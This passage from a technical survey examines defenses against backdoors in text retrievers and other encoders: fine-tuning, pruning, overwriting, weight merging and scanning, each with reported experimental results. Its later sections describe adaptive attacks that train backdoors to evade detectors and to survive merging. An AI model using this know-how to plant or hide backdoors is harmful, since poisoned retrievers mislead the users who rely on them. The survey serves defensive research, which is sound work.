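Magnitude pruning affects a backdoor only if the backdoor depends on small weights. Fine-pruning can find a backdoor neuron without knowing the trigger, but only if clean inputs don't activate that neuron. That is doubtful for a trigger such as "author", because the neurons that respond to it probably also respond to clean questions about books and writers.

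### Tests on a backdoored E5 retriever

Xu and colleagues tried to repair E5 retrievers that react to "author", using 27,500 clean pairs. For clean fine-tuning, they trained for 5 to 30 epochs and tested the model every 5 epochs. For pruning, they set the smallest 30% of the weights in the linear layers to zero and kept them there while fine-tuning on the same schedule. This is magnitude pruning, so the result is little evidence of how well fine-pruning works.

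The quality of a search agent's answers was measured by F1, the word overlap between the agent's answer and the correct one. Each dataset had 1,000 questions, which were tested with and without the trigger. A method called BPO was also tried on a different backdoored model.

| Model | HotpotQA, clean | HotpotQA, triggered | TriviaQA, clean | TriviaQA, triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted backdoor, before repair | 54.0 | 25.6 | 72.4 | 46.7 |
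| After clean fine-tuning | 55.5 | 25.5 | 70.6 | 47.5 |
| After 30% pruning and fine-tuning | 54.2 | 25.5 | 71.7 | 47.6 |
| Starting model for BPO, before repair | 57.0 | 28.1 | 71.2 | 48.7 |
| After BPO, many target documents | 53.6 | 27.5 | 70.6 | 47.7 |
| After BPO, one target document | 56.0 | 26.0 | 71.0 | 48.0 |

The original E5 scored 55.5 on HotpotQA and 72.2 on TriviaQA, so a full repair would have brought the scores on triggered questions close to those values. Clean fine-tuning and pruning left the triggered scores almost unchanged. The largest gain was 0.9 points on TriviaQA, where the gap between clean and triggered questions was about 26 points. An average over 1,000 questions can have a standard error of up to 1.6 points, so this gain may be due to chance.

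The table also shows the defenses at their best, because Xu and colleagues reported the checkpoint with the highest triggered F1 for each method and dataset. A real defender doesn't know the trigger and so couldn't select a checkpoint this way.

The experiment covers one retriever, one trigger word and one amount of data. The repair pairs and the attacker's clean examples, 27,500 of each, came from the same official training data. Xu and colleagues don't say whether the two sets overlap. If they overlap heavily, the model had already trained on much of the repair data and would have had little new to learn from it.

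The clean pairs probably included some questions containing the trigger word "author". If the word was as common in them as in TriviaQA (0.8%) or MuSiQue (3.0%), it appeared in 220 to 825 of the 27,500 questions. Fine-tuning on these pairs did not remove the backdoor either, perhaps because the passages the backdoor promotes were rarely among the training candidates.

### Planting a known backdoor and removing it

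Backdoor purification via overwriting (BPO) is a 2026 defense for image classifiers. The defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to ignore that trigger. If both backdoors rely on the same weights, this training should also damage the attacker's.

Xu and colleagues adapted this to retrieval. They first trained the model for five epochs to return wrong documents for queries containing a trigger they chose themselves. The wrong document was either the right one for another query or a single document used for all queries. They then trained the model for up to ten epochs to return the correct documents, with a penalty that pushes weights toward zero.

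Planting and removing the defender's backdoor worked as intended. In the single-document version, the chosen document ranked first for 100% of the queries with the defender's trigger after planting and for 0% after removal. However, the attacker's backdoor remained. Triggered F1 was below its starting value at every checkpoint, and clean F1 also fell in the best cases.

The starting scores for BPO match those of the targeted backdoor, which retrieves the article about Pavia Cathedral, while the other two repairs started from the untargeted one, so the table doesn't compare BPO with them on the same model. Xu and colleagues note that their version differs from the original image method in its optimizer and training budget, and they leave an effective adaptation for retrieval to future work.

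### When forgetting has worked

Clean fine-tuning has removed backdoors from other text encoders when the defender had much more new data. *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* (2021), which introduced the POR attack, tested whether nine triggers in a BERT model survived fine-tuning to classify Amazon reviews. It measured how many copies of a trigger an attacker had to insert to change the label. With small fine-tuning sets, this number barely changed for most triggers. At 128,000 reviews, some triggers had lost most of their effect, and at 512,000 the attack no longer worked.

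More epochs did not substitute for more data. Over 25 epochs on the same reviews, the number of copies needed rose a little and then leveled off. The paper's explanation is that a converged model learns nothing new from repeated examples. This fits the results on E5, where 30 epochs on the same 27,500 pairs did no better than five. A defender with several hundred thousand unused pairs might do better, but Xu and colleagues did not test that.

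In the experiments on Amazon reviews, the effect of fine-tuning also depended on the kind of trigger word. Fine-tuning weakened "bad" and "great" most. An attacker needed an average of 14.8 copies of "bad" and 8.4 of "great", but only 2.1 copies of neutral words such as "can". This is probably because training the model to classify reviews changes how it represents words that express an opinion.

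The word "the" still worked as a trigger after fine-tuning on 8,000 clean reviews that contained it more than 40,000 times. The model reacted to "the" only when a text contained it often enough, so most ordinary reviews probably never activated the backdoor and could not correct it.

Wei and colleagues found the same pattern in RoBERTa with a POR backdoor. The attack success rate gradually fell as they fine-tuned on more news articles, but it stayed high when they froze the encoder and trained only a few added parameters. A defender who trains a small layer on top of a frozen retriever should expect it to stay high too.

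The way an attacker implants a backdoor also affects how quickly it fades. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022) describes fine-tuning classifiers for German traffic signs on Belgian signs. A backdoor from poisoned training data faded slowly, and one written directly into the weights disappeared after one epoch. A backdoor built into the network's structure remained.

### Changing the training objective

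Defenders can also make fine-tuning on clean data more effective by changing the loss. In 2023, Bansal, Singhi and colleagues introduced CleanCLIP, a defense for CLIP models trained on poisoned image–caption pairs. CleanCLIP fine-tunes on clean pairs with the usual loss for matching images to captions, plus losses that match each image and each caption to an altered copy of itself. These extra losses make each encoder rely more on the content of its own input and weaken the planted link between the image trigger and the attacker's caption.

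The combination greatly reduced the attack success rate. It needs pairs but no class labels, so it is one of the closest precedents for repairing a retriever. A text version could train the model to give similar embeddings to a question and a copy of it with a word deleted.

Verma, Bhatt and colleagues later found that CleanCLIP's success depends on the objective used to train the poisoned model. They trained models on three and six million pairs with different objectives and then applied CleanCLIP. When the original objective was stronger, the backdoor survived, even after an extensive search for better settings. A likely explanation is that CleanCLIP's extra losses have little effect on a model already trained with them. Someone defending a retriever usually doesn't know which losses the supplier used, and so can't tell in advance whether this repair will work.

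### Targeting the weights that hold the backdoor

Token unlearning searches for the backdoor in the table that assigns a vector to each token. Jiang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Token Unlearning*, trained only this table on a poisoned dataset and found that the vectors of trigger words moved much farther than other vectors. With a rare word as the trigger, the difference was about 0.1, compared with 0.01 when they trained the whole model. Their defense, BTU, flags the tokens whose vectors move most over three rounds of this training. In those vectors, it replaces the coordinates that changed most with the corresponding coordinates of the padding token, which carries no meaning. It then fine-tunes the model on a small amount of clean data.

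Backdoor Token Unlearning (BTU) lowered the attack success rate below 10% on three classification datasets when the trigger was an inserted word or sentence. But it protects someone who trains a model on suspicious data, and someone who downloads a retriever doesn't have that data.

A defender with a clean base model could instead look for token vectors that differ unusually between the two checkpoints. Given the difference of 0.01, this signal would probably be faint if the attacker trained the whole model. Replacing the suspicious vectors might not help either. In *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All*, a backdoored BERT gave the same outputs for triggered texts after its token table was replaced with a clean BERT's (cosine similarity 1.00), because the backdoor was in the layers above the table.

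Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks*, looked for the backdoor in the channels of image classifiers. Their method, IMS, learns two numbers between 0 and 1 for every channel. The number $a$ says whether the channel serves the clean task or the backdoor, and $s$ says whether both need it. These give a mask and an inverse mask:

$$a' = \sigma\big(k(a-0.5)\big) + s\,\sigma\big(k(0.5-a)\big), \qquad \bar a' = \sigma\big(k(0.5-a)\big) + s\,\sigma\big(k(a-0.5)\big)$$

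where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function and $k$ makes it steep. If $s$ is 0, one mask keeps the channel and the other removes it. If $s$ is 1, both keep it.

IMS uses the inverse mask to generate substitutes for the unknown trigger. For each clean image, it searches for a change that alters the full model's output and has the same effect on a copy without the clean-task channels. Such a change probably works through the backdoor. IMS then adjusts the masks until these changes no longer affect the output of the model without the suspected backdoor channels.

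The table gives medians over 288 combinations of attack, architecture, dataset and poisoning rate, with 2, 10 and 100 clean images per class. FT-SAM is a fine-tuning defense that looks for weights where the loss stays low even if the weights shift slightly. The recovery gap measures how far the repaired model is from classifying triggered images correctly, and lower is better.

| Method | ASR (%) | Relative loss of clean accuracy (%) | Recovery gap (%) |
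|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-pruning | 29.5 / 6.0 / 12.4 | 3.2 / 6.2 / 0.4 | 66.5 / 56.1 / 36.7 |
| IMS | 5.6 / 4.7 / 4.2 | 17.3 / 9.8 / 6.5 | 38.9 / 28.5 / 21.2 |
| FT-SAM | 4.6 / 4.8 / 3.3 | 19.0 / 3.6 / 0.0 | 55.3 / 33.7 / 15.5 |

With ten images per class, all three methods brought the ASR to 6% or less, but many triggered images still got a wrong label. Similarly, repairing a retriever could stop the planted document from appearing without bringing the right one back. Repair of an untargeted backdoor can be judged only by whether the correct results return.

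Most of these models were convolutional networks, while text retrievers are transformers. Dunnett and colleagues also tested IMS on vision transformers against three attacks. The median ASR was at most 7% for two attacks, but between 67% and 73% for the third, which uses a different trigger for each image.

Results on a language model were also modest. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi, 2025) compares six ways of removing attention heads from a backdoored BERT model that classifies movie reviews. One method scores each head by the size of the classification loss gradient on clean data, removes the lowest-scoring heads, and stops when accuracy falls below 85%. The paper measures the share of negative reviews that the model called positive when the trigger was present.

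When the trigger was a sentence structure, the model mislabeled 41.7% of negative reviews containing it after ordinary fine-tuning and 31.7% after the best pruning method. When the trigger was a writing style, the shares were 35.4% and 28.1%. Ordinary fine-tuning at a higher learning rate did almost as well as pruning, with 33.4% for sentence structure and 28.2% for writing style, so most of the improvement didn't require pruning. These figures should be compared with a clean model's error rate, since even a clean model would mislabel some negative reviews.

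### What a retriever can use instead of labels

Most of these defenses assume class labels, but they use them for different purposes.

| Method | What the original needs | What a retriever could use |
|---|---|---|
| Clean fine-tuning | Labeled clean inputs | Clean query–document pairs |
| Fine-pruning | Clean inputs to find idle neurons, labels for fine-tuning | Clean queries to find idle neurons, pairs for fine-tuning |
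| CleanCLIP | Image–caption pairs | Query–document pairs and altered copies of each text |
| BTU | The poisoned training set with its labels | The suspicious training pairs, with a contrastive loss |
| IMS | A few labeled images per class | Clean queries and a fixed set of documents |
| Attention-head pruning by gradient | Labeled texts | A contrastive loss to score heads, retrieval accuracy to decide when to stop |

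IMS is easier to adapt to retrievers than its requirements suggest. Dunnett and colleagues assume labeled images, but their losses compare the model's outputs with each other, not with the labels. The losses do need a probability for each class, and a retriever can produce a similar distribution by applying a softmax to a query's scores against a fixed set of documents. The set wouldn't have to include the attacker's target, as long as the trigger changes the scores of the documents in it.

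### The cost of a new index

Unlike a repaired classifier, a repaired document encoder takes effect only after the documents are re-encoded into a new index. Xu and colleagues' schedules imply 18 rounds of encoding, six each for clean fine-tuning, pruning and BPO.

At 1,000 passages per second, 21 million passages take about 6 hours to encode, and 18 rounds take more than 4 days. A defender can reject a failed repair sooner by testing it on a small sample, since 50,000 passages take less than a minute to encode. But a small sample has fewer near ties at the top of the ranking, so the final check still requires the full index. Re-encoding only part of that index doesn't work, because it would mix vectors from two models.

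The defender can avoid re-embedding the documents by keeping their vectors fixed and training only the query encoder to match them. This is the natural choice against an attack such as Clop and Teglia's, which changes only the query encoder. If the defender has the original query encoder, restoring it removes the backdoor completely and keeps the index valid.

E5 and Contriever use the same network for queries and documents. A defender can repair a copy for queries and keep the original for documents, but the original still contains the backdoor. If it reacts to "author" in a passage as it does in a query, new passages with that word could end up in the wrong part of the embedding space, and an attacker who can add documents might exploit this.

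### Using a trusted model

A clean reference gives the defender something that clean pairs cannot, which is a target output for any input, including inputs that contain a trigger. The defender could insert a random word $w$ into each query $x$ and train the repaired encoder $f$ so that the word has the same effect as in the reference $r$:

$$\min_f\ \mathbb{E}_{x,w}\,\big\lVert f(x\oplus w) - \big[f_0(x) + r(x\oplus w) - r(x)\big]\big\rVert^2$$

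Here $f_0$ is a frozen copy of the suspect model. For a query without an inserted word, the target is the suspect model's own output, so the model keeps what it learned from legitimate fine-tuning. The method requires no relevance labels, but both models must share an embedding space.

Random insertion covers single-word triggers well. If the defender inserts one random word into each of a million training queries, each word in a 30,000-word vocabulary appears about 33 times. Any particular phrase of several words would hardly ever appear, and the defender would need to change the text in other ways to cover triggers based on grammatical errors. The method would also erase new word meanings that the suspect model learned legitimately, such as the legal sense of "consideration".

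When a repair trains a retriever to imitate a teacher, the teacher has to be the reference model, not the suspect one. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) describes backdoors that pass from a teacher language model to students trained on its outputs, with high attack success rates in the students. Training a new retriever to imitate a suspect one could therefore copy the backdoor.

The simplest way to use a trusted base model is to discard the suspect model and fine-tune the base on the clean pairs. The defender in the E5 experiments had 27,500 clean pairs. Even without fine-tuning on them, the original E5 scored 55.5 on HotpotQA, more than twice what any repaired model scored on triggered questions. Retraining is certain to remove a backdoor in the suspect's weights if the base and the data are clean. The defender should also build the network from a trusted implementation, since a backdoor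 in the architecture would survive new weights.

Repair makes sense mainly when the suspect model learned something that the defender's training pairs can't reproduce, perhaps from a large private dataset. In that case the defender can also average the suspect model's weights with the base model's, which takes no training data.

### Checking a repair without the trigger

A defender who doesn't know the trigger can test words one at a time as possible triggers. Inserting each of 30,000 words into 50 queries gives 1.5 million texts, which take 25 minutes to encode at 1,000 per second. The defender runs the same texts through a clean reference model and looks for words that move the repaired model's embeddings much more than the reference's. Two-word triggers have too many combinations for this test, so the defender would have to go back to trigger inversion.

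Copies of the reference with planted backdoors can test the repair as well as the scanner. If the planted backdoors survive exactly the same repair, it probably didn't remove the real one either. The repair must not use the planted triggers. BPO trained directly on its own trigger, so the fall from 100% to 0% measured only how well the model had learned what it was trained to do. Removing the planted backdoors is weaker evidence than failing to remove them, because the attacker may have trained the real backdoor longer or differently.

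Scanning the model again is also useful, but a lower detector score doesn't prove that the repair worked, as Xu and colleagues showed when they concealed the backdoor in E5. It is safer to take every trigger recovered before the repair, test it on held-out queries, and compare the results with those of the reference.

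## Repair by merging model weights

A defender can try to repair a suspect retriever without knowing the trigger by merging it with other models, which means averaging their weights. If only one of the merged models has the backdoor, averaging shrinks the weight changes that produce it and keeps what the models have in common. Nobody appears to have published a test of merging on a backdoored retriever or sentence encoder, so the evidence comes from text classifiers, generative language models and CLIP image encoders.

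### The arithmetic of averaging

The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the plain average of the weights as the most basic form of merging. Its effect is easiest to see through task vectors. If $N$ models started from the same base weights $\theta_0$, the task vector of model $i$ is the change that fine-tuning made, $\tau_i = \theta_i - \theta_0$. The average is then

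$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \theta_i = \theta_0 + \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \tau_i$$

The base weights stay at full size, and each model's own change shrinks to $1/N$. A change that all the models made also stays at full size, because $N$ copies of $1/N$ add up to one. The table shows two invented weights, one that every model changed while learning to retrieve and one that only the backdoored model changed.

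| | Weight for the shared skill | Weight for the backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the backdoored model | +0.12 | +0.42 |
| Change in each clean model | +0.12 | 0 |
| Average of two models | +0.12 | +0.21 |
| Average of three models | +0.12 | +0.14 |
| Average of seven models | +0.12 | +0.06 |

Training never changes real models in exactly the same way, so merging also loses some of the skill they share. It weakens anything that only the suspect model learned as much as it weakens the backdoor, and that knowledge is the main reason to repair a retriever instead of discarding it. A defender who knows which model is suspect and has good clean ones could leave the suspect out of the merge. Merging makes the most sense for someone who has several retrievers and doesn't know which of them, if any, has a backdoor.

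### Why the attack can fail suddenly

Reducing the backdoor's weights to a third doesn't reduce the ASR to a third. In the earlier example with three documents, the larger shift moved the query from (1, 0) to (0.6, 0.8) and put the refrigerator advertisement ahead of the storage advice by 0.14. Suppose this shift shrinks in proportion to the backdoor's weights, which is only roughly true of a real network. The table gives the advertisement's margin over the storage advice for that backdoor and one that shifts the query twice as far.

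| Models averaged | Share of the shift that remains | Margin, original backdoor | Margin, backdoor twice as strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | +0.14 | +0.95 |
| 2 | 50% | −0.27 | +0.14 |
| 3 | 33% | −0.41 | −0.14 |
| 7 | 14% | −0.56 | −0.45 |

The original backdoor needs about 83% of its shift to work, so averaging the weights with one clean model stops it. The stronger backdoor still works at full effect in an average of two models but fails in an average of three. Each query has its own threshold, so the attack success rate over many queries falls steeply once the remaining shift drops below most of the thresholds.

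### Tests on text classifiers

Arora, He and colleagues (2024) first proposed merging as a defense against backdoors in *Here's a Free Lunch*. They fine-tuned BERT on four tasks: classifying the sentiment of movie reviews, detecting offensive language, classifying news by topic, and judging whether a sentence answers a question. In each attack, 20% of the training examples carried a trigger and the attacker's label. The table gives the ASR on movie reviews.

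| Trigger | Backdoored model alone | Averaged with one clean model | Five backdoored models averaged | Those five and a clean model | Clean model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 100% | 59% | 17% | 13% | 9% |
| An inserted sentence | 100% | 35% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| A sentence structure | 96% | 39% | 21% | 19% | 17% |
| Synonyms in place of the original words | 98% | 66% | 37% | 32% | 22% |
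| Several words associated with the label | 82% | 58% | 49% | 48% | 41% |

The last column shows the lowest attack success rate a repair can realistically reach, since the altered reviews mislead even a clean model. After merging with one clean model, most of these attacks still worked on more than a third of the reviews. Averaging the five backdoored models with each other worked better, even though none was clean. Each had a different trigger, so for any one trigger the other four served as clean models, and averaging shrank the backdoor's change to the weights to a fifth. The averaged model was 93% accurate on ordinary reviews, slightly better than the backdoored models.

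Across the four tasks, merging all six models lowered the average ASR from 95% to 26%, compared with 20% for a clean model. Three of the four competing defenses left it between 43% and 79%. The fourth, DAN, which flags inputs with unusual internal representations, lowered it to 20%, further than merging did. Arora and colleagues object that DAN needs to know exactly how many inputs are poisoned, which a real defender doesn't know.

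The ASR after merging depends on which clean models are used as well as how many. When Arora and colleagues merged the model containing the rare-word backdoor with one clean model, the ASR was 78% if the clean model was trained on Amazon reviews and 99.5% if it was trained on IMDB reviews. Merging halved the backdoor's weight change in both cases, so the difference must come from how the clean model's own weights affect triggered text. Across these two models and a third trained on Yelp reviews, the ASR averaged 87% after merging with one clean model and 41% with two, and it was 13% with all three. The ASR would have been 50%, 33% and 25% if it had shrunk in proportion to the backdoor's weight change, so it fell more steeply than that.

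Training length also mattered. Merging a backdoored model trained for nine epochs with a clean model trained for three left an ASR of 67%, much higher than for the other combinations. Longer training probably makes the backdoor's change larger, as in the right-hand column of the margin table, and the attacker decides how long to train. Averaging all six models was less sensitive to these differences. Two more elaborate methods, Fisher merging and TIES, gave average ASRs of 27% and 25% over the four tasks, compared with 26% for plain averaging.

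Arora and colleagues also merged backdoored generative models with a single clean one. For a backdoor that made a model write a fixed string, merging cut the attack success rate from 98.5% to 2%. On a benchmark of easy science questions, the merged model scored 53%, above the backdoored model's 45% but below the clean model's 57%.

### Adding and subtracting backdoors

Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Vectors*, apply the same arithmetic to backdoors. They fine-tune one model on clean data and another on the same task with a backdoor, and call the difference between their weights the backdoor vector, $b = \theta_{\text{backdoored}} - \theta_{\text{clean}}$. Averaging one backdoored model with $N-1$ clean ones therefore gives the average of $N$ clean models plus $b/N$. When they added increasing amounts of $b$ to a clean CLIP image encoder, the ASR rose sharply instead of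 steadily, and accuracy on clean images barely changed. For a backdoor with a simple fixed patch, merging one backdoored encoder with nine clean ones reduced the ASR to 0.2–0.3%.

Subtracting the backdoor vector $b$ should remove the backdoor without diluting anything else. The defender doesn't have $b$, but might be able to estimate it from a trigger recovered by inversion. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) reports that the knowledge behind a trigger is separable from clean knowledge in CLIP's weights and can be removed with vector arithmetic. The method needs about a hundredth of the data that earlier CLIP defenses used, and it works with reconstructed triggers when the real one is unknown.

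A defender could train a copy of a suspect retriever to respond more strongly to a recovered trigger, then subtract the resulting weight change from the original. This is untested, and would remove only the backdoors whose triggers the scan had found. It also assumes that weight changes add up linearly, which Pawlak and colleagues note tends to be true of large pre-trained models. Even then, subtracting too much would damage ordinary retrieval.

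### Backdoors that survive merging

An attacker can design a backdoor to survive merging. Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) found in *BadMerging* that existing backdoors in CLIP models fell below 20% ASR after merging, because the merge scales down each model's contribution. They then designed a backdoor that doesn't depend on that scale. It kept an ASR above 90% when the attacker supplied only one of the merged models, and the existing defenses they tried did not stop it. It could also affect tasks that other contributors' models added to the merge.

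Pawlak and colleagues tested this attack against their average of ten models. The ASR was 27% on one image dataset and 84% on another, compared with under 0.3% for the simple patch. They attribute its resilience to weaknesses already present in the shared base model. Every partner inherits those weaknesses, so averaging in clean models does not remove them. The triggers also had some effect on merges that contained only clean models, much like the natural trigger that Wang and colleagues found in OpenAI's CLIP. Pawlak and colleagues also built a stronger version that kept an ASR of at least 97% when merged with nine clean models.

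Pawlak and colleagues also propose a defense, which they describe as a simple baseline. It relies on their observation that backdoor vectors from these attacks resemble each other. The defender plants a backdoor with a plain white square, computes its vector and subtracts a fraction of it from the merged model. Subtracting a fraction of 0.3 lowered the attack success rate (ASR) from 27% to 21% on one dataset and from 84% to 67% on the other. A fraction of 0.5 lowered it to 11% and 51%, and reduced accuracy by about 0.7 points. Against the strengthened attack, a fraction of 0.3 left the ASR at 95% or higher.

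*From Parameters to Feature Space* (2026) tests another defense against BadMerging. It reports both the ASR of the repaired model and the average ASR across all mixtures of the repaired and unrepaired weights. A low average suggests that the backdoor would not easily return if someone later merged the two.

### Merging models for different tasks

Averaging is a weaker defense when the clean models have never learned the backdoored model's task. *Mitigating the Backdoor Effect for Multi-Task Model Merging via Safety-Aware Subspace* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) merged six CLIP image encoders, each fine-tuned on its own task. The two trained on satellite images had backdoors. Averaging lowered the attack success rate (ASR) on the satellite tasks only from 99% to 93%, although it shrank each model's weight changes to a sixth. Adding a clean model for each satellite task brought the average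 ASR to 30%, compared with 54% over all six tasks without them. Clean models that know the task apparently pull triggered inputs toward the right answer as well as diluting the backdoor.

Yang and colleagues also report that merging carries backdoors over to clean tasks. The model for reading house numbers was clean, but averaging raised the ASR on its task from 36% to 73%. Much of this increase may be ordinary error, since accuracy fell from 96% to 66%. Merging methods that kept accuracy at 92% to 93% gave an ASR of 38% to 46%, so the real transfer was probably much smaller.

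Their safety-aware method, Defense-Aware Merging (DAM), tries to leave the harmful changes out of the merge. It works in four steps:

1. For each task, search for a small image change that disturbs the merged model's predictions, as a substitute for the unknown trigger.
2. Learn one mask over the weights that marks where the tasks interfere with each other.
3. Learn another mask that marks the weights most sensitive to the substitute triggers.
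4. Return the marked weights to their values in the base model.

The search alternates between the two masks and uses unlabeled images. DAM lowered the ASR on the two satellite tasks to 64%, compared with 71% for the best existing merging method and 33% for clean models. One of the two tasks still had an ASR of 86%, so the backdoor still worked. Accuracy over all six tasks was 85%, about one point below the best method. Step 4 helps only if the base model is clean.

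Other methods replace parts of a model instead of averaging all its weights. *Defending against Backdoor Attacks via Module Switching* notes that averaging protects reasonably well with several related models but less well with only a few, and it swaps modules between models to break up the backdoor. *Cut the Deadwood Out* (2025) needs only one other model. It chooses which modules of the suspect model to replace by weighing the loss of ordinary performance against a signal of the backdoor, and it reports good results even when the other model isn't trustworthy. Retrievers have no standard equivalent of that signal, although a trigger recovered by inversion could supply one.

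### What merging retrievers requires

Developers of embedding models already merge weights to improve quality. *Nemotron ColEmbed V2* (2026), which describes models that search document pages as images, lists Qwen3-Embedding, Gemini Embedding and EmbeddingGemma as examples. The Nemotron models are averages of four or eight models trained with different data and random seeds, and they were 0.8% to 1.5% more accurate than the best single model. Averaging models from one supplier gives little protection against a backdoor, because the same poisoned dataset could be in every model's training data.

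A defender can merge retrievers from different suppliers only if their architectures and output dimensions match, because averaging pairs up the weights one by one. A model with 1,024 outputs, for example, has 256 with no counterpart in a model with 768. The models must also use the same pooling, the step that turns the token vectors into one embedding. If one model takes the first token's vector and the other averages all of them, the merged weights have been trained for neither method.

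The models should also come from the same base. The survey of merging methods notes that models without a common starting point need their hidden units aligned before averaging. Encoders have a further problem because contrastive training fixes only the similarities between embeddings, whereas a classifier's labels fix the meaning of each output, so that the third means "sports" in every copy. Two encoders could rank all documents identically while every coordinate of one has the opposite sign of the other's. If they differed only in the sign of their last layer's weights, averaging would set those weights to zero.

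Starting the models from one base and changing them only modestly usually prevents this. For CLIP models, Zhang and colleagues note that the usual methods also freeze the text encoder to keep the models' embedding spaces compatible. A defender could similarly keep a trusted document encoder fixed and merge only the query encoders. Otherwise, the merged model needs a new index.

Merging may reduce performance even when the models are compatible. *ModernVBERT* (2025) describes merging a retriever with its own earlier checkpoint from before contrastive training. The merged model was worse at document retrieval than either original, although some other tasks benefited. The simplest repair, averaging a suspect retriever with the base model it came from, may therefore also harm retrieval.

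### Choosing the merge weights

Choosing merge weights for retrieval quality can weaken the defense. *Modular Expert Merging for Biomedical Retrieval* (2026) chooses them by testing many combinations on held-out retrieval tasks. A backdoored retriever performs normally on these tasks, so the search could give it a weight of 0.9 and keep 90% of the weight change that implanted the backdoor. A defender should limit the weight of any single model before looking at retrieval accuracy.

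*Effect of Model Merging in Domain-Specific Ad-hoc Retrieval* (2025) merges a retriever with a model trained on a specialist domain, but takes the tokenizer and token vectors from the retriever alone. If that retriever had a backdoor, any part of the backdoor stored in its token vectors would carry over unchanged.

Model Stock, a method covered in *Bagging-Based Model Merging for Robust General Text Embeddings* (2026), dilutes a backdoor more than plain averaging. It moves the average of the models back toward the base, keeping a share

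$$t = \frac{N\cos\theta}{1+(N-1)\cos\theta}$$

of the average change, where $\cos\theta$ is the average cosine similarity between the models' task vectors. Pawlak and colleagues measured similarities of about 0.55 between CLIP models trained on the same task. For two such models, $t$ is 0.71, so a backdoor in one of them keeps 35% of its change instead of 50%. The shared skill also shrinks, to 71%.

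### Checkpoints with the same compromised parent

The $1/N$ calculation assumes that the backdoor is in one model's task vector. If the base model already had it, the backdoor is part of $\theta_0$, which averaging keeps in full. Seven retrievers fine-tuned from a compromised parent would all contain it, and merging them would average only the changes made in fine-tuning. If three of the seven came from that parent and the other four from a clean version, the backdoor would keep 3/7 of its strength, close to the 1/2 left by averaging one backdoored model with one clean one.

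Arora and colleagues tested a backdoor planted in pre-trained weights, and merging removed it. But they merged the affected models with models fine-tuned from an ordinary copy of BERT, not from the compromised weights.

Public checkpoints with different names and publishers can therefore count as a single source for dilution. A defender who has a trusted original of the base model can check for this by computing each candidate's task vector relative to it. Models that inherited the same large change will have unusually similar task vectors. A small shared backdoor could still go unnoticed, because models trained for the same task already resemble each other.

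Xu and colleagues did not test merging as a repair for their backdoored E5 model. Averaging its weights with those of the original E5 would be an easy first experiment, but a limited one, since the original already retrieves well and the backdoored copy has learned little else worth keeping. A more informative test would start with a retriever that had learned something useful from private data along with the backdoor, merge it with independent clean retrievers from the same base, and measure how much of the useful learning and the backdoor remains at each merge weight.

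## Backdoors built with the defense in mind

The designers of most attacks described so far did not know which defense they would face. An attacker who does know can mount an adaptive attack, training the backdoor to suppress whatever the defense measures. Several teams have attacked their own scanners this way. Their results give some idea of what an attacker loses by evading the defense, in attack success, control over the embeddings of triggered inputs, or accuracy on ordinary inputs.

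### Collapse of the triggered embeddings

DECREE looks for a small patch that makes all embeddings alike. To hide from it, an attacker has to spread the triggered embeddings out while keeping them close enough to the target for the attack to work. Feng and colleagues trained small image encoders (ResNet18) under increasing pressure to do both. The table gives averages over ten encoders at each level of pressure.

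| Pressure to hide | DECREE score (alarm below 0.1) | ASR | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.056 | 99.7% | 76.2% |
| Low | 0.084 | 93.6% | 73.0% |
| Medium | 0.140 | 69.9% | 72.5% |
| High | 0.276 | 31.0% | 72.1% |

At medium pressure the backdoor passed DECREE's scan, scoring 0.14 against the threshold of 0.1, but its ASR fell from 99.9% to 69.9%. (The appendix gives the starting ASR as 99.7%, and the table uses that figure.) Feng and colleagues conclude that it is difficult to evade DECREE while keeping a high ASR.

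An attacker may be able to just pass the threshold while losing fewer than 30 points of ASR. A straight line between the low and medium rows crosses it at an ASR of about 87%. Raising the threshold would catch more of these encoders, but some clean ResNet18 encoders already scored below 0.1.

CTRL, the attack with a faint image-wide pattern, also had a similar score, about 0.23, but with a higher ASR, at least 60% in the tests by Zheng and colleagues. The comparison is rough because the encoders were different, but it suggests that the 31% in the last row reflects one way of hiding a backdoor rather than a limit on every method.

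In a retriever, triggered queries can spread only so far apart while staying close to the planted document. If their average cosine similarity to the document is $s$, their average similarity to each other is at least $s^2$. This is because the average similarity between queries equals the squared length of their mean vector, whose component in the document's direction is $s$. At $s = 0.9$, the minimum is 0.81.

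The floor helps a defender only if it is higher than the similarity between ordinary queries. In the earlier example, the encoder gives matching texts a similarity of 0.8 and unrelated texts 0.7. A planted document has to score a little above 0.8 to rank first, so the triggered queries need an average similarity to each other of only about 0.64, which is lower than that of unrelated texts. A backdoor at this floor would produce no collapse for the defender to detect. An untargeted backdoor has no floor, because its queries don't have to be close to any particular document.

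### A fixed output vector

LMSanitator searches for the output vectors that an attacker has assigned to triggers, and each extra vector gives the search another solution to find. Wei and colleagues therefore tried planting only one or two vectors, with 30 models per setting.

The scanner detected every BERT model and at least 90% of the smaller RoBERTa models. On RoBERTa-large, it detected 77% of the models with a single one-word trigger and 80% of those with a single phrase, compared with 28 of 30 in the main experiment, where the same attack planted six triggers. An attacker who plants a single vector gives up coverage of unknown tasks. But someone who backdoors a retriever already knows that the task is retrieval, and may want to promote only one document, in which case they lose nothing by planting a single vector.

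Wei and colleagues also trained backdoors whose outputs for the same trigger were scattered instead of nearly identical. The table shows the results for the POR attack on RoBERTa-base, tested on news classification. The expected label is the one the model assigns to the trigger alone.

| Pressure to scatter | Models detected | ASR | Triggered inputs given the expected label | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
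| Lowest | 100% | 100% | 99% | 92% |
| Low | 100% | 99% | 97% | 90% |
| Medium | 50% | 78% | 38% | 89% |
| High | 3% | 41% | 18% | 88% |
| Highest | 0% | 21% | 10% | 85% |

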